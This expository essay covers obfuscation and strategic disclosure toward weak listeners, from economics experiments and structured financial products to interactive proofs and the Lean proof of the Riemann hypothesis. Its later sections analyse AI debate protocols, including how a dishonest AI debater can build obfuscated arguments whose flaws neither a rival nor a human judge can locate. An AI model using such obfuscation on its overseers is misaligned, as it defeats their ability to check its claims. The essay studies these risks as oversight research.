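Jin and colleagues used a model of the receiver to compare the two explanations. This receiver knows how often each secret number comes with a long report, makes errors at the rate measured in the test, and applies Bayes' rule. The receiver also guesses at random in 7.4 percent of cases, a rate they estimated from short reports. They then made 12.6 percent of receivers naive, meaning that these receivers think a report's length is unrelated to the secret number. In another version, receivers overrated their arithmetic as much as participants did on the test. The table shows how far guesses exceeded the secret number. The last column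 weights each range by roughly how often it came with a long report.

| | Numbers 1–3 | Numbers 4–7 | Numbers 8–10 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual guesses | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 | +0.38 |
| Correct beliefs | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 | +0.18 |
| With naivety | +0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 | +0.21 |
| With overconfidence | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 | +0.34 |
| With both | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.89 | +0.35 |

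High guesses for low numbers are weak evidence of bias. Nobody can guess below 1, so mistaken guesses about a 1 or a 2 are mostly too high even if the receiver reasons well. The model with correct beliefs still produces nearly half of the average excess, largely because it includes random guesses. Overconfidence explains most of the rest, and naivety adds little.

In a further test, 70 participants did more sums after learning exactly how often each answer would occur. The frequencies were those of the long reports in their own session, so participants no longer had to work out the sender's motives. They still overestimated the 1s by 0.95 and the 2s by 0.82 on average, compared with 1.33 and 1.27 for the same people in the game. The difference isn't statistically significant, although the sample was small. Correct beliefs about the sender may therefore do little to protect receivers who trust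 their own calculations too much.

These participants may also have concentrated on the sum and forgotten the frequencies, an error that psychologists call base-rate neglect. Adding base-rate neglect to the model that already included overconfidence didn't improve the predictions, but the test with 70 people can't distinguish the two errors.

### Why sellers complicate

Economists have proposed several other reasons for obfuscation, some of which don't require receivers to make mistakes. In Carlin (2009), *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets*, firms that sell the same product can make their prices hard to understand. This keeps some buyers from learning which firm is cheapest, so firms can charge more. Competition doesn't solve the problem, because firms tend to add complexity as competition increases. *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets* tested the model in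 a laboratory with one-, two- and three-part prices. When computers simulated Carlin's buyers, sellers with higher prices chose complex prices more often. The evidence for this was weaker with human buyers.

Ellison and Wolitzky (2012), in *A search cost model of obfuscation*, wanted to explain why a single firm would make its price hard to learn. If complexity raises prices for the whole industry, each firm might prefer to let the others create it. In their model, some buyers know every price, and the rest have to spend time at each shop to learn its price. These buyers can't see how long a shop will take until they are there. They are fully rational, but each extra hour of shopping bothers them more than the one before.

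Suppose a buyer's first hour of shopping costs her the equivalent of $5 and her second $10, and the next shop will take an hour. If the first shop gives its price immediately, she moves on if she expects to save more than $5. If it keeps her for an hour, she moves on only if she expects to save more than $10. A shop can therefore raise its price a little without losing her if it also slows her down a little. When slowing buyers down costs the shops nothing, the highest price in equilibrium therefore can't be below what a monopolist would charge. Faster web pages or shorter drives may not help buyers, because shops make up for them with more obfuscation. A monopolist in this model has no reason to obfuscate, since the buyer has no other shop to go to.

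Ellison and Wolitzky also describe a version of their model in which a second hour of shopping is no worse than the first, but buyers don't know how long shopping normally takes. So someone who has spent an afternoon getting one quote from a builder will expect the next quote to take an afternoon too.

In *Complicating to Persuade?*, Perez-Richet and Prady (2012) consider a certifier, such as a rating agency, that decides whether to approve a product. The sender knows whether the product is good and chooses how complex to make the report. The certifier sees how complex the report is and decides how much effort to spend understanding it. Senders with bad products copy the complexity chosen by senders with good ones, so the certifier learns nothing about quality from complexity alone.

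Whether senders complicate or simplify their reports depends on what the certifier would do without reading. Suppose 80 percent of products are good and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A certifier who understands nothing approves everything, while one who understands a little rejects some products that look bad, including a few good ones. Even a sender with a good product may therefore prefer a report that is hard to read. But complexity also makes good products harder to recognise, which works against the sender, so Perez-Richet and Prady can guarantee that reports become too complex only by assuming a limit on how well the certifier could ever understand one. If the certifier would reject the product without reading, senders simplify their reports.

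The buyers and certifiers in these two models have correct expectations, so the average-belief rule holds for them. They lose time and money and make worse decisions because of obfuscation, but their beliefs are not too favourable on average.

In Aghamolla and Smith (2022), *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, complexity can also inform. A company's manager has news about its value and wants a high share price. Everyone can follow a simple statement, but it may leave out too much to be useful. Experts learn everything from a detailed technical statement, while other investors learn nothing from it. The manager can also pad a statement with irrelevant detail. Experts recognize the padding, but other investors can't tell it from real technical detail.

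In one of their examples, half of the investors are experts. An average investor learns the news with probability 0.5 from a detailed statement, 0.3 from a simple one and 0.15 from a padded one. A manager with very good news gives the details because she wants investors to learn it, while one with very bad news pads the statement. Managers whose news is in between make a simple statement, because padding would make experts suspect something worse. As in Dye's model of silence, this doesn't unravel because some managers can't choose what kind of statement they make.

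So complex statements come from both the best and the worst companies. Aghamolla and Smith prove that an equilibrium always exists in which a complex statement is good news on average and a simple one is bad news. In that equilibrium, an investor who always treated complexity as a bad sign would undervalue the companies with the best news.

### True but vague

A speaker can also make a report less useful without making it harder to read. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) gives the example of a college that ranks 10th and calls itself a "top 10" college. In the paper's experiment, 158 people played 15 rounds in fixed roles, and the senders had secret numbers from 0 to 5. Some senders could give any range that contained their number, while others could only give the exact number or say nothing.

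A sender with a 2 does best to say "between 2 and 5". A sophisticated receiver assumes the lowest number in the range, as Grossman's apple buyers do, and guesses 2, while a naive receiver takes the middle and guesses 3.5. Senders mostly chose ranges like this, and receivers' guesses clustered at the bottom and the middle of the range. Deversi and colleagues classify 57 percent of receivers as sophisticated and the rest as naive.

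Banning ranges reduced the share of rounds in which senders disclosed their number from 75 percent to 52 percent. The ban still helped naive receivers. If the sender with a 2 says nothing, a naive receiver guesses the overall average of 2.5, which is closer to 2 than a guess of 3.5. Sophisticated receivers did slightly, but not significantly, worse under the ban. Receivers as a group did significantly better only when Deversi and colleagues left out the 30 percent of rounds in which senders hadn't followed the best strategy. They decided to leave out those rounds after seeing the data, though they argue that firms make fewer such mistakes than students do.

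Receivers in this experiment became more sophisticated with practice. Interpreting a range requires no calculation, so perhaps they had less to learn than receivers who faced the long sums, who also had to learn how often they were wrong.

Ordinary language gives speakers more freedom in what they say than ranges do. A 2025 experiment, *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, found that free-text messages made communication more efficient but benefited senders more than receivers. Senders in the experiment were allowed to lie, so the result may not apply to truthful senders.

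### Investments, insurance and company reports

In 2007 the French bank Crédit Agricole sold an investment called Jayanne 4, which raised more than €2 billion from households. It promised to return the buyer's money after eight years, plus the larger of two amounts. The first was 5 percent for each of the first three years, and another 5 percent for each later year in which the worst of a basket of four stock indices was no lower than at the start. The second was the average of the basket's six-monthly gains, up to a maximum of 100 percent. In 2015 it paid 116 percent of the original investment, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 115 percent.

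*Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016) analyses the payoff formulas of 53,541 products of this kind, worth about €1.45 trillion, which banks sold in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010. The paper measures complexity in three ways: the number of features in the formula, the number of scenarios that affect the payoff, and the length of the description. Products became more complex over the period. Banks advertised higher best-case returns on the more complex products, earned more from them and paid buyers less. Savings banks, whose customers tend to have lower incomes, sold more complex products than commercial banks did.

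In 2010 the French regulator limited these formulas to three features if buyers could lose their capital. Like Zuckerman's fixed layouts for mortgage pools, this rule governs the form of a disclosure rather than its content.

People also make expensive mistakes with simpler products. Jin and colleagues cite a study by Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor of 23,894 employees at an American firm. The employees chose from health insurance plans that differed only in their premiums and in how they shared costs. Most chose a plan that was worse than another available plan no matter how much care they needed. Their excess spending equaled 24 percent of their premiums. This is evidence that people struggle to compare such plans, but not that anyone designed the menu to confuse them.

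### When complexity has a reason

Some financial products and reports are complicated for good reasons. A bank might add features to an investment because customers want protection against particular risks, and a company with operations in 40 countries can't describe its taxes in a paragraph. In the number game, one number would always have been enough, so any added complexity is needless. Field studies have to find some other way to separate needless complexity from the unavoidable kind.

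Célérier and Vallée compare what the two explanations predict. If complexity helps buyers share risk, complex products could well have higher advertised returns and more risk, as the data show. But risk sharing doesn't explain why products become more complex when interest rates fall, or why the complex ones are more profitable for banks. Both patterns make sense if banks use complexity to offer an attractive best-case return to customers who are disappointed with ordinary savings. In the published version of the study, Celerier and Vallee (2017) describe complexity as "a by-product" of this strategy, so banks needn't have added it to confuse anyone.

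Vokata (2022) points out that investors differ in ways researchers can't observe, and some may value features that look useless. This makes it hard to prove from prices and returns alone that a product exploits its buyers.

Aghamolla and Smith sorted American companies' quarterly reports from 1994 to 2019 into ten groups by how the share price moved around the earnings announcement. Reports were hardest to read when the news was very good or very bad. This remained true after they controlled for the complexity that a company's business makes unavoidable, though such controls can only remove the sources of complexity that researchers know how to measure. The pattern was stronger for companies with many institutional investors, who are more likely to follow technical detail. The differences are small, however. The group averages all lie between roughly 19.5 and 19.7 on the Fog index, which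 estimates the years of schooling a text requires.

### From long sums to impossible ones

Most people can add 20 small numbers in a minute and usually get the sum right, but more time wouldn't help a buyer find a booby trap among mortgage pools. The number game therefore tests how people weigh an answer they have worked out against what they know about the sender. We learn much less from it about people who can't work out any answer.

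Among the fastest quarter of guesses about long reports, receivers who believed that such reports came with higher numbers also guessed higher. Jin and colleagues take this to mean that people who don't attempt the sum rely on their beliefs about senders, though some of the fast guessers may just have been quick at adding. If the interpretation is right, an obviously impossible calculation could mislead people less than a tedious one, because they would have no answer of their own to trust too much.

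That assumes people notice that they haven't solved the problem. Someone with a 257-page company report may read the summary, do some easier calculation and trust the result. Jin and colleagues cite evidence that overconfidence grows as tasks get harder, which would make this problem worse. In *The Complexity of Economic Decisions*, Gabaix and Graeber (2024) propose that people make larger errors on harder problems and respond less to changes in the facts. Disclosing news in a complicated form would then reduce both what a sender gains from good news and what it loses from bad news.

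Receivers in the number game also had two advantages that a buyer of complex securities may lack. They could see that a report was needlessly long and infer something about the secret number from that, even if they never added it up. A buyer gets no such clue from a portfolio's complexity, because a rigged portfolio looks just like an honest one. Receivers also learned the truth within a minute or so, 30 times in a row, but they still guessed too high.

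## Can checkable proofs or an opposing speaker restore the limits?

A listener in the number game who doubts a sum can only add the numbers up again. Many other calculations are much quicker to check than to do, so a speaker with more computing power can do the work and give the listener the result in a form they can check. The listener who couldn't factor 39,888,977 needs one multiplication to confirm that it equals 7,019 × 5,683, and a quick test to confirm that both factors are prime. Computer scientists call information that makes such a check possible a certificate.

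Certifying that something exists is often easier than certifying that it doesn't. Questions in NP have short certificates for "yes" answers, and questions in coNP have them for "no" answers. The honest bank could not prove to its buyers that its portfolio was clean, because nobody knows a short certificate for that.

Some questions have certificates for both answers. For example, the complete list of a number's prime factors shows whether any of them ends in 3. For such questions, the unraveling argument works even with a weak listener. Any seller with a favourable answer can prove it, so the listener can take a missing certificate as bad news. This assumes that sellers can find their certificates, which is easy if they chose the primes but not if they were given only the product.

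### Proving a count by answering questions

In an interactive proof, the listener asks randomly chosen questions after the speaker has committed to an answer. This lets the speaker prove far more, including the exact counts that a Bayesian listener needs.

The meeting of Ann, Ben and Cara, with its eight equally likely attendance lists, shows how. At least one of them was there, and if Ann and Ben both were, so was Cara. Write a, b and c for their attendance, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The formula

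(1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)) × (1 − ab(1 − c))

equals 1 for every attendance list that fits both statements and 0 for every other list. Adding it up over all eight lists therefore counts the lists that fit.

The speaker adds up the formula over Ann and Ben only, leaves c open, and announces the result, 2 + 2c. The listener sets c to 0 and then to 1 and gets two lists without Cara and four with her, so the probability that she attended is 2/3. But a speaker who wanted to exaggerate could lie and announce 1 + 4c, which gives one list without Cara and five with her.

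To test the answer, the listener picks a random number for c, say 10, which need not be a possible value for attendance. The true expression gives 22 and the false one gives 41. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a liar will almost certainly have to defend another false number.

With c fixed at 10, the speaker adds up the formula over Ann only and leaves b open. The honest result is 11 for every b, so the values at b = 0 and b = 1 add up to the required 22. A liar needs them to add up to 41 and has to lie again. The listener picks a random b, say 7, and the honest speaker announces (54a − 53)(63a + 1). Its values at a = 0 and a = 1 are −53 and 64, which add up to 11. Finally, the listener picks a random a, say 2, and puts all three numbers into the original formula. The formula and the honest speaker's last expression both give 6,985, while a liar's last expression would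 almost certainly give a different number.

With 50 people, this takes 50 rounds instead of checking a quadrillion lists. The listener draws the random numbers from a huge range and keeps the numbers manageable by working with remainders after division by a large prime. With 200 statements and a 20-digit prime, a lie gets through less than once in a trillion attempts. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised this method around 1990.

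Adi Shamir soon extended it to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. A polynomial-time listener can verify the answer to any of these problems by questioning a speaker with unlimited computing power (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*). Theorists write this as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. A seller with enough computing power could therefore prove the price of a 50-layer compound option to a buyer with a laptop.

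So a checkable proof lets a weak listener get the exact posterior from a stronger speaker without trusting the speaker's arithmetic, provided that the speaker can do the counting and is willing to. This solves the problem of inference from content but not inference from selection, because the proof covers only what the 200 statements imply and not whether the speaker knew a 201st.

### Seventeen million lines

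On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, runs to about 17 million lines. Mathematicians had to judge it even though it was too long for anyone to read. At one line per second without a break, reading it would take more than six months.

The proof is in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and Alpöge wrote no ordinary paper for referees. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that a second kernel, written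 independently by other programmers, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

Understanding the proof takes longer than checking it. Within a day of the release, Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, had run checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

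On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the Lean version of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's standard library. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two comparison tools confirmed that the proved theorem exactly matches Mathlib's version. Several checkers accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) explains that these two were needed because AI models had become very good at finding software bugs that year, and a short burst of discoveries had revealed bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers.

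A reader who trusts these small programs no longer has to trust the 17 million lines, but still has to read the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. The post's version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and three zeros satisfy the equation. Most statements of current research are longer. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and a reader would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure what it had proved.

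A correct proof can also support a different claim from the one a reader has in mind. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more. A reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean that a computer had checked the main result would have drawn a false conclusion from a true statement.

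A proof also doesn't show what its author left out. An engineer could supply a correct formal proof that a bridge design will carry 40 tonnes in still air, without mentioning that it fails in a moderate wind. The kernel would accept the proof in seconds. To protect herself, the buyer has to decide in advance which theorem she wants proved, including the wind conditions it must cover, and refuse anything else.

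### Genuine reports that never arrive

Certificates don't hold a sender to its disclosure policy either. *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography* (Azar, 2026) considers a regulator that tests banks and publishes results. Publishing everything could start a run on a bank, so the regulator commits to a partly random policy, like the prosecutor's test. Each result carries a certificate that it came from this policy. But the regulator sees the result before depositors do and can withhold it if it is unwelcome. Depositors then see genuine results, but not in the proportions the policy implies.

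Suppose the prosecutor can secretly run the test up to three times and hand over only one of the reports. An innocent defendant then gets at least one "guilty" report with probability 1 − (4/7)³, or 81 percent, compared with 43 percent for a single test. A judge who believes there was only one test applies Bayes' rule to the wrong policy, so she convicts 87 defendants out of 100 instead of 60, which exceeds the q/t cap.

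Azar's remedy is to hide from the sender which report the policy drew. The sender still learns the state, and the receiver gets the report with a certificate that it came from the announced policy. Azar proves that this arrangement is equivalent in cryptographic power to secure two-party computation, which lets two parties compute a result jointly while each learns only the output meant for them.

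The proof uses a simpler task called random oblivious transfer. One party receives two random bit strings, and the other receives one of the two, chosen at random. The first party never learns which string the second received, and the second never learns the other string. Certified persuasion accomplishes this task when the state consists of the two strings and the policy reveals one of them at random, because the sender doesn't see which one is drawn.

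In the other direction, suppose a sender has two messages, and a receiver wants to read one of them without revealing which. The sender uses the two random strings as pads to mask the messages, one for each. The receiver has only one pad and tells the sender whether to swap the pads. Since the sender doesn't know which pad the receiver has, this request doesn't reveal which message the receiver wants. The sender then masks both messages, and the receiver can unmask only the one they wanted. Cryptographers showed in the 1980s that this kind of transfer can replace any trusted go-between whose task is an efficient computation. The go-between needed for persuasion is a program that draws a report from the policy and shows it only to the receiver.

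Limits on computing power help the receiver here, although they usually hurt it. A sender that could solve the hard problems behind the scheme's secrecy, such as factoring, could undo that secrecy. The scheme can still work when the sender is far more powerful than the receiver, as long as the sender can't solve those problems. But nobody has proved that they are hard.

The sender can also refuse to take part after seeing the state. But the refusal is public and can't depend on the draw, so the receiver can treat it as a sceptical listener treats silence. Azar leaves it to auditors to establish that the bank's accounts are accurate. The judge or depositor still has to work out what the policy implies about each report.

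### Rival speakers

Another way to deal with omissions is to let someone with opposite interests speak. In the painting example, the speaker who blamed the brothers left out the car. If the brothers have a lawyer who knows about the car, he will mention it, and the listener will see that neither brother did it.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985; journal version 1986), Milgrom and Roberts studied when competition between interested parties reveals the truth. According to the summary in *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021), a sceptical receiver can always get the parties to reveal the truth, and in some cases competition makes them do so even when the receiver isn't sceptical.

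Even an unsophisticated listener will make the right decision in equilibrium if two conditions hold. All the speakers know the whole truth and can prove it, and for every wrong decision the listener might make, at least one speaker would prefer the right one. That speaker would gain by disclosing everything, so no wrong decision can be an equilibrium. The listener doesn't have to know what the speakers want or infer anything from what they leave out.

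Even with several speakers, a listener may not hear an important fact. Two companies that sell rival painkillers will expose each other's side effects, but neither gains by telling a patient that the pain will go away on its own. A rival may also not know the missing fact. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) notes that most earlier work assumes all informed senders have the same information. In its model, each sender draws separate evidence and may have none.

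Opposed interests also help when senders choose what to find out. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020), senders whose gains are each other's losses commit to experiments, as the prosecutor does. If the receiver chooses from a finite list of actions, she learns enough to pick her best one, except in special cases. The paper also mentions other models in which competition reduces disclosure.

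Limited attention can even strengthen competition. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) models two senders competing for a receiver who needs effort to take in information. If the effort is great enough, she listens to only one of them. In one equilibrium, that sender tells her as much as she wants to know, because she could otherwise switch to his rival, who offers full information.

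But these receivers understand whatever they choose to hear. When the whole truth fills a long technical file, disclosing all of it may not change a weak listener's mind. The rival has to find the part that matters and present it in a form the listener can check. Someone who knows where a bank hid its booby trap can do this by listing the classes and pools. Someone who only suspects a trap would have to search for it, and may not find it even if it is there.

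### Debate before a weak judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question while a person judges who is right. They wanted a way to train AI on tasks that people can't evaluate directly. Unlike the senders in most of the models so far, debaters are free to lie, so their opponents have to expose false statements as well as omissions.

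Irving and colleagues proved that with optimal debaters, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE. Such a debate resembles a board game with a limited number of moves. A novice can't tell from the opening position whether White can force a win. But if two perfect players play the game out, the novice only has to recognise who won.

One speaker is enough for PSPACE in an interactive proof, but a second can help when the computation relies on human judgment. The method for counting attendance lists works because the listener can put 10 in place of Cara's attendance in a formula. Human judgment has no formula. An expert can say whether a study is sound, but not what the verdict would be if 10 were put in place of its soundness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgment as a black box, which answers questions but can't be taken apart. They note that IP = PSPACE is false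 for computations that consult a black box, and that two competing speakers can get around this.

Their own protocol, doubly-efficient debate, also does away with the need for debaters of unlimited power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the setting with a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The reviewer must decide, among other things, whether each study has clear methodological flaws. The debate has three steps:

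1. One AI writes out the whole review, including its prediction of what a human expert would say about each study.
2. The other AI points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. A person checks that step, and the answer decides the debate.

If the review takes T steps, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments is a small constant, however long the review is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judges whose answers vary between occasions, and they formalised the main theorem for that case in Lean. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's effort by how many bits of the debate the judge must read, and also concludes that a complex task may require very little human judgment.

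The drawback is that the first debater has to write out every step in a form a person could judge. An AI may have a much shorter route to the answer that people can't follow. To save work, a debater could state only the main subclaims, let the opponent pick one to challenge, and break down only that one. Repeating this should lead quickly to a step that a person can check.

### Flaws that neither side can find

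Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. B knows that A is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true and one is false. B challenges one claim, and A divides that interval into ten in the same way. B has to challenge the false claim every time, but finding it each time would amount to factoring the number. B can only guess, and would have to guess correctly about 300 times in a row.

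Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A doesn't know where the flaw is either, and needed little computing power to create it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) notes that such arguments also arose naturally when people debated physics problems in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

In the example with the primes, B could explain the quick test to the judge. Often B has no such test and can only say that one of the many steps must be wrong. A dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct argument, and in both cases almost every step the judge checks is valid.

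A speaker can do something similar almost without lying. If A says separately of each of the ten intervals that it has a 90 percent chance of containing no factor, all ten statements are calibrated. A listener who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong, and may not notice that together they don't support the conclusion.

### Estimating instead of pointing

In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the second debater no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability, which may depend on how the earlier subclaims turned out. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the subclaim she picked, and in the last round a person judges the remaining claim.

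In every round but the last, Alice's score depends on how Bob's estimate for the current claim compares with what his new estimates for its parts imply. She gains points if the two differ in the direction she predicted and loses points if they differ in the other. Her score in the last round depends on how Bob's estimate compares with the human's judgment. The points at stake grow by a constant factor each round. If Bob lies at the start, he must later contradict either himself or the human, and Alice then gains more than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

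Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about one percentage point. Since Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, she earns almost nothing.

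The theorem generalises this. Let n be the length of the question and ε a small number. An Alice who answers honestly can expect a score of at least

(1 − ε)/n

on almost all questions, however much computing power Bob has. This requires that she can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is stable in a sense explained below. For any strategy Alice might use, honest or not, there is also a Bob who limits her average score to

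(share of questions she answers correctly)/n + η

where η is as small as one likes. A smaller η takes more computing power, but Bob needs only a moderate multiple of what Alice has. Alice therefore does best by being right. If she commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it, then in every equilibrium she answers more than a share 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly, provided that the conditions on her arguments hold often enough.

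Bob succeeds because Alice can't tell his probabilities from the truth, much as the medical board couldn't tell predicted outcomes from real ones. The two cases also share a weakness. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. It shows that a small enough Bob exists, but he would have to be found by training. His size also grows with 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, and this factor is about a million for ten subclaims and a trillion for twenty.

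An argument is stable if small errors about its parts cause only smaller errors about its conclusion. Formally, if every subclaim's probability changes by less than ε, the conclusion's probability must change by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1 (the theorem uses ρ = 1/2). Suppose a conclusion depends on all 100 steps of an argument, and every step is correct. If Bob gives each step a 99 percent chance instead of 100, the conclusion's probability falls from 100 percent to 37 percent. So a dishonest Bob could reject a correct proof while being only slightly wrong about each step.

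An honest Alice may lose with an unstable argument, but instability doesn't help a dishonest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. They show how to make an argument stable by backing each human judgment with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. Safety then depends on the pieces really being independent, which the protocol can't check.

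Brown-Cohen and Irving summarised the result online in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Barnes praised the mathematics but objected that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. The original difficulty was telling honest complicated arguments from obfuscated ones. One could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. In Barnes's view, the new protocol doesn't solve the original examples, and the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can add up, including every proof that needs all its steps to be correct. Irving agreed that the result left the practical question open and hoped for more experiments with people.

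Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two must have similar knowledge and ability, for example because they are copies of the same model. A stronger Alice could find arguments that Bob can't defend against. This requirement is a serious restriction outside AI training, since a company that sells complex products may have much better analysts than anyone who speaks for its customers.

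### How much can one error change?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either object that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or pick one subclaim at random for the next round.

In their example, Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 are lies. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a one in four chance of finding a lie. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support her, a single lie could have created the false majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he would object.

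This depends on a measure called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ (not the ρ above). It is 4 when two-thirds of the papers are on Alice's side, and 100 for a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct. If the debate has d rounds and every step has a sensitivity of at most ρ, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, Bob needs something like a few thousand debates to be confident of exposing a lie. Checking everything would mean looking at 99⁵ items, more than nine billion.

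This holds for every question and every strategy of Alice's, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average. Bob also only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on its subclaims, not which of them are false, so if she knows more than he does, she loses much of that advantage. But Li and colleagues didn't extend debate to new kinds of arguments, and it still can't handle long chains in which every link matters. They prove that if the only way to use human judgment is to ask for it, no protocol can use fewer than about ρᵈ questions on the same argument.

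Proof checkers are best suited to those chains. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would depend on every step, and a computer could check them all because none would require human judgment. A safety report or literature review consists largely of such judgments, so a proof checker can't verify it, but its author can often support the conclusion with many separate pieces of evidence. Weak listeners have the most trouble with an argument that depends on a long series of human judgments all being correct.

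Experiments with real judges give debate some support. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews studies in which both human and AI judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When both judge and adviser were human, many of the judge's mistakes arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can point this out.

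*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Some judges began with a true general view of the topic and others with a false one. The study collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from language models. Debate led the people, but not the weaker models, to correct their judgments. Researchers who substitute a weak model for a human judge may therefore underestimate how much an opposing speaker can help a person.

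## How large is the gap between human listeners and AI speakers?

A speaker can be ahead of a listener in four ways. It may have more computing power, so it can run the same method for longer. It may know a better algorithm, which finishes in hours what the listener's method couldn't finish in centuries. It may have more facts. Or it may have a better model of the listener, which lets it predict what the listener will conclude from each message.

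The theorems about NP-hard problems and one-way functions concern a gap in computing power and algorithms. Experiments with AI speakers and human listeners measure a different gap, because they mostly test how the speaker's facts and knowledge of the listener affect persuasion.

### More computing power

Factoring shows how little raw computing power helps with a hard problem. In February 2020 a French and American team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit product of two primes from a public challenge. SciTechDaily reported that this took 2,700 years of processor time across tens of thousands of machines. The record stood for more than six years. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) credits Eric Lu with factoring RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. According to a PostQuantum.com headline from the same month, RSA-896, which has 270 digits, was factored 16 days later with the help of Claude.

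A speaker who hides two 300-digit primes in their product still has a wide margin. By a standard estimate of the running time of the number field sieve, the method behind the 2020 record, a team with a thousand times as much computing power could have factored a number of about 330 digits instead of 250. Factoring a 600-digit product would take roughly 100 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-250. This margin assumes that nobody finds a better method.

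### A better algorithm

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message. Each signer has a secret key that is supposed to be impractical to work out from public information, even with a quantum computer. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

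HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers had already proved that a certain kind of extra symmetry in the grid would help an attacker, but they didn't know whether anyone could find such a symmetry efficiently. Two copies of the model worked on the idea, and one dismissed it as infeasible while the other made it work. The researcher who guided them had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices.

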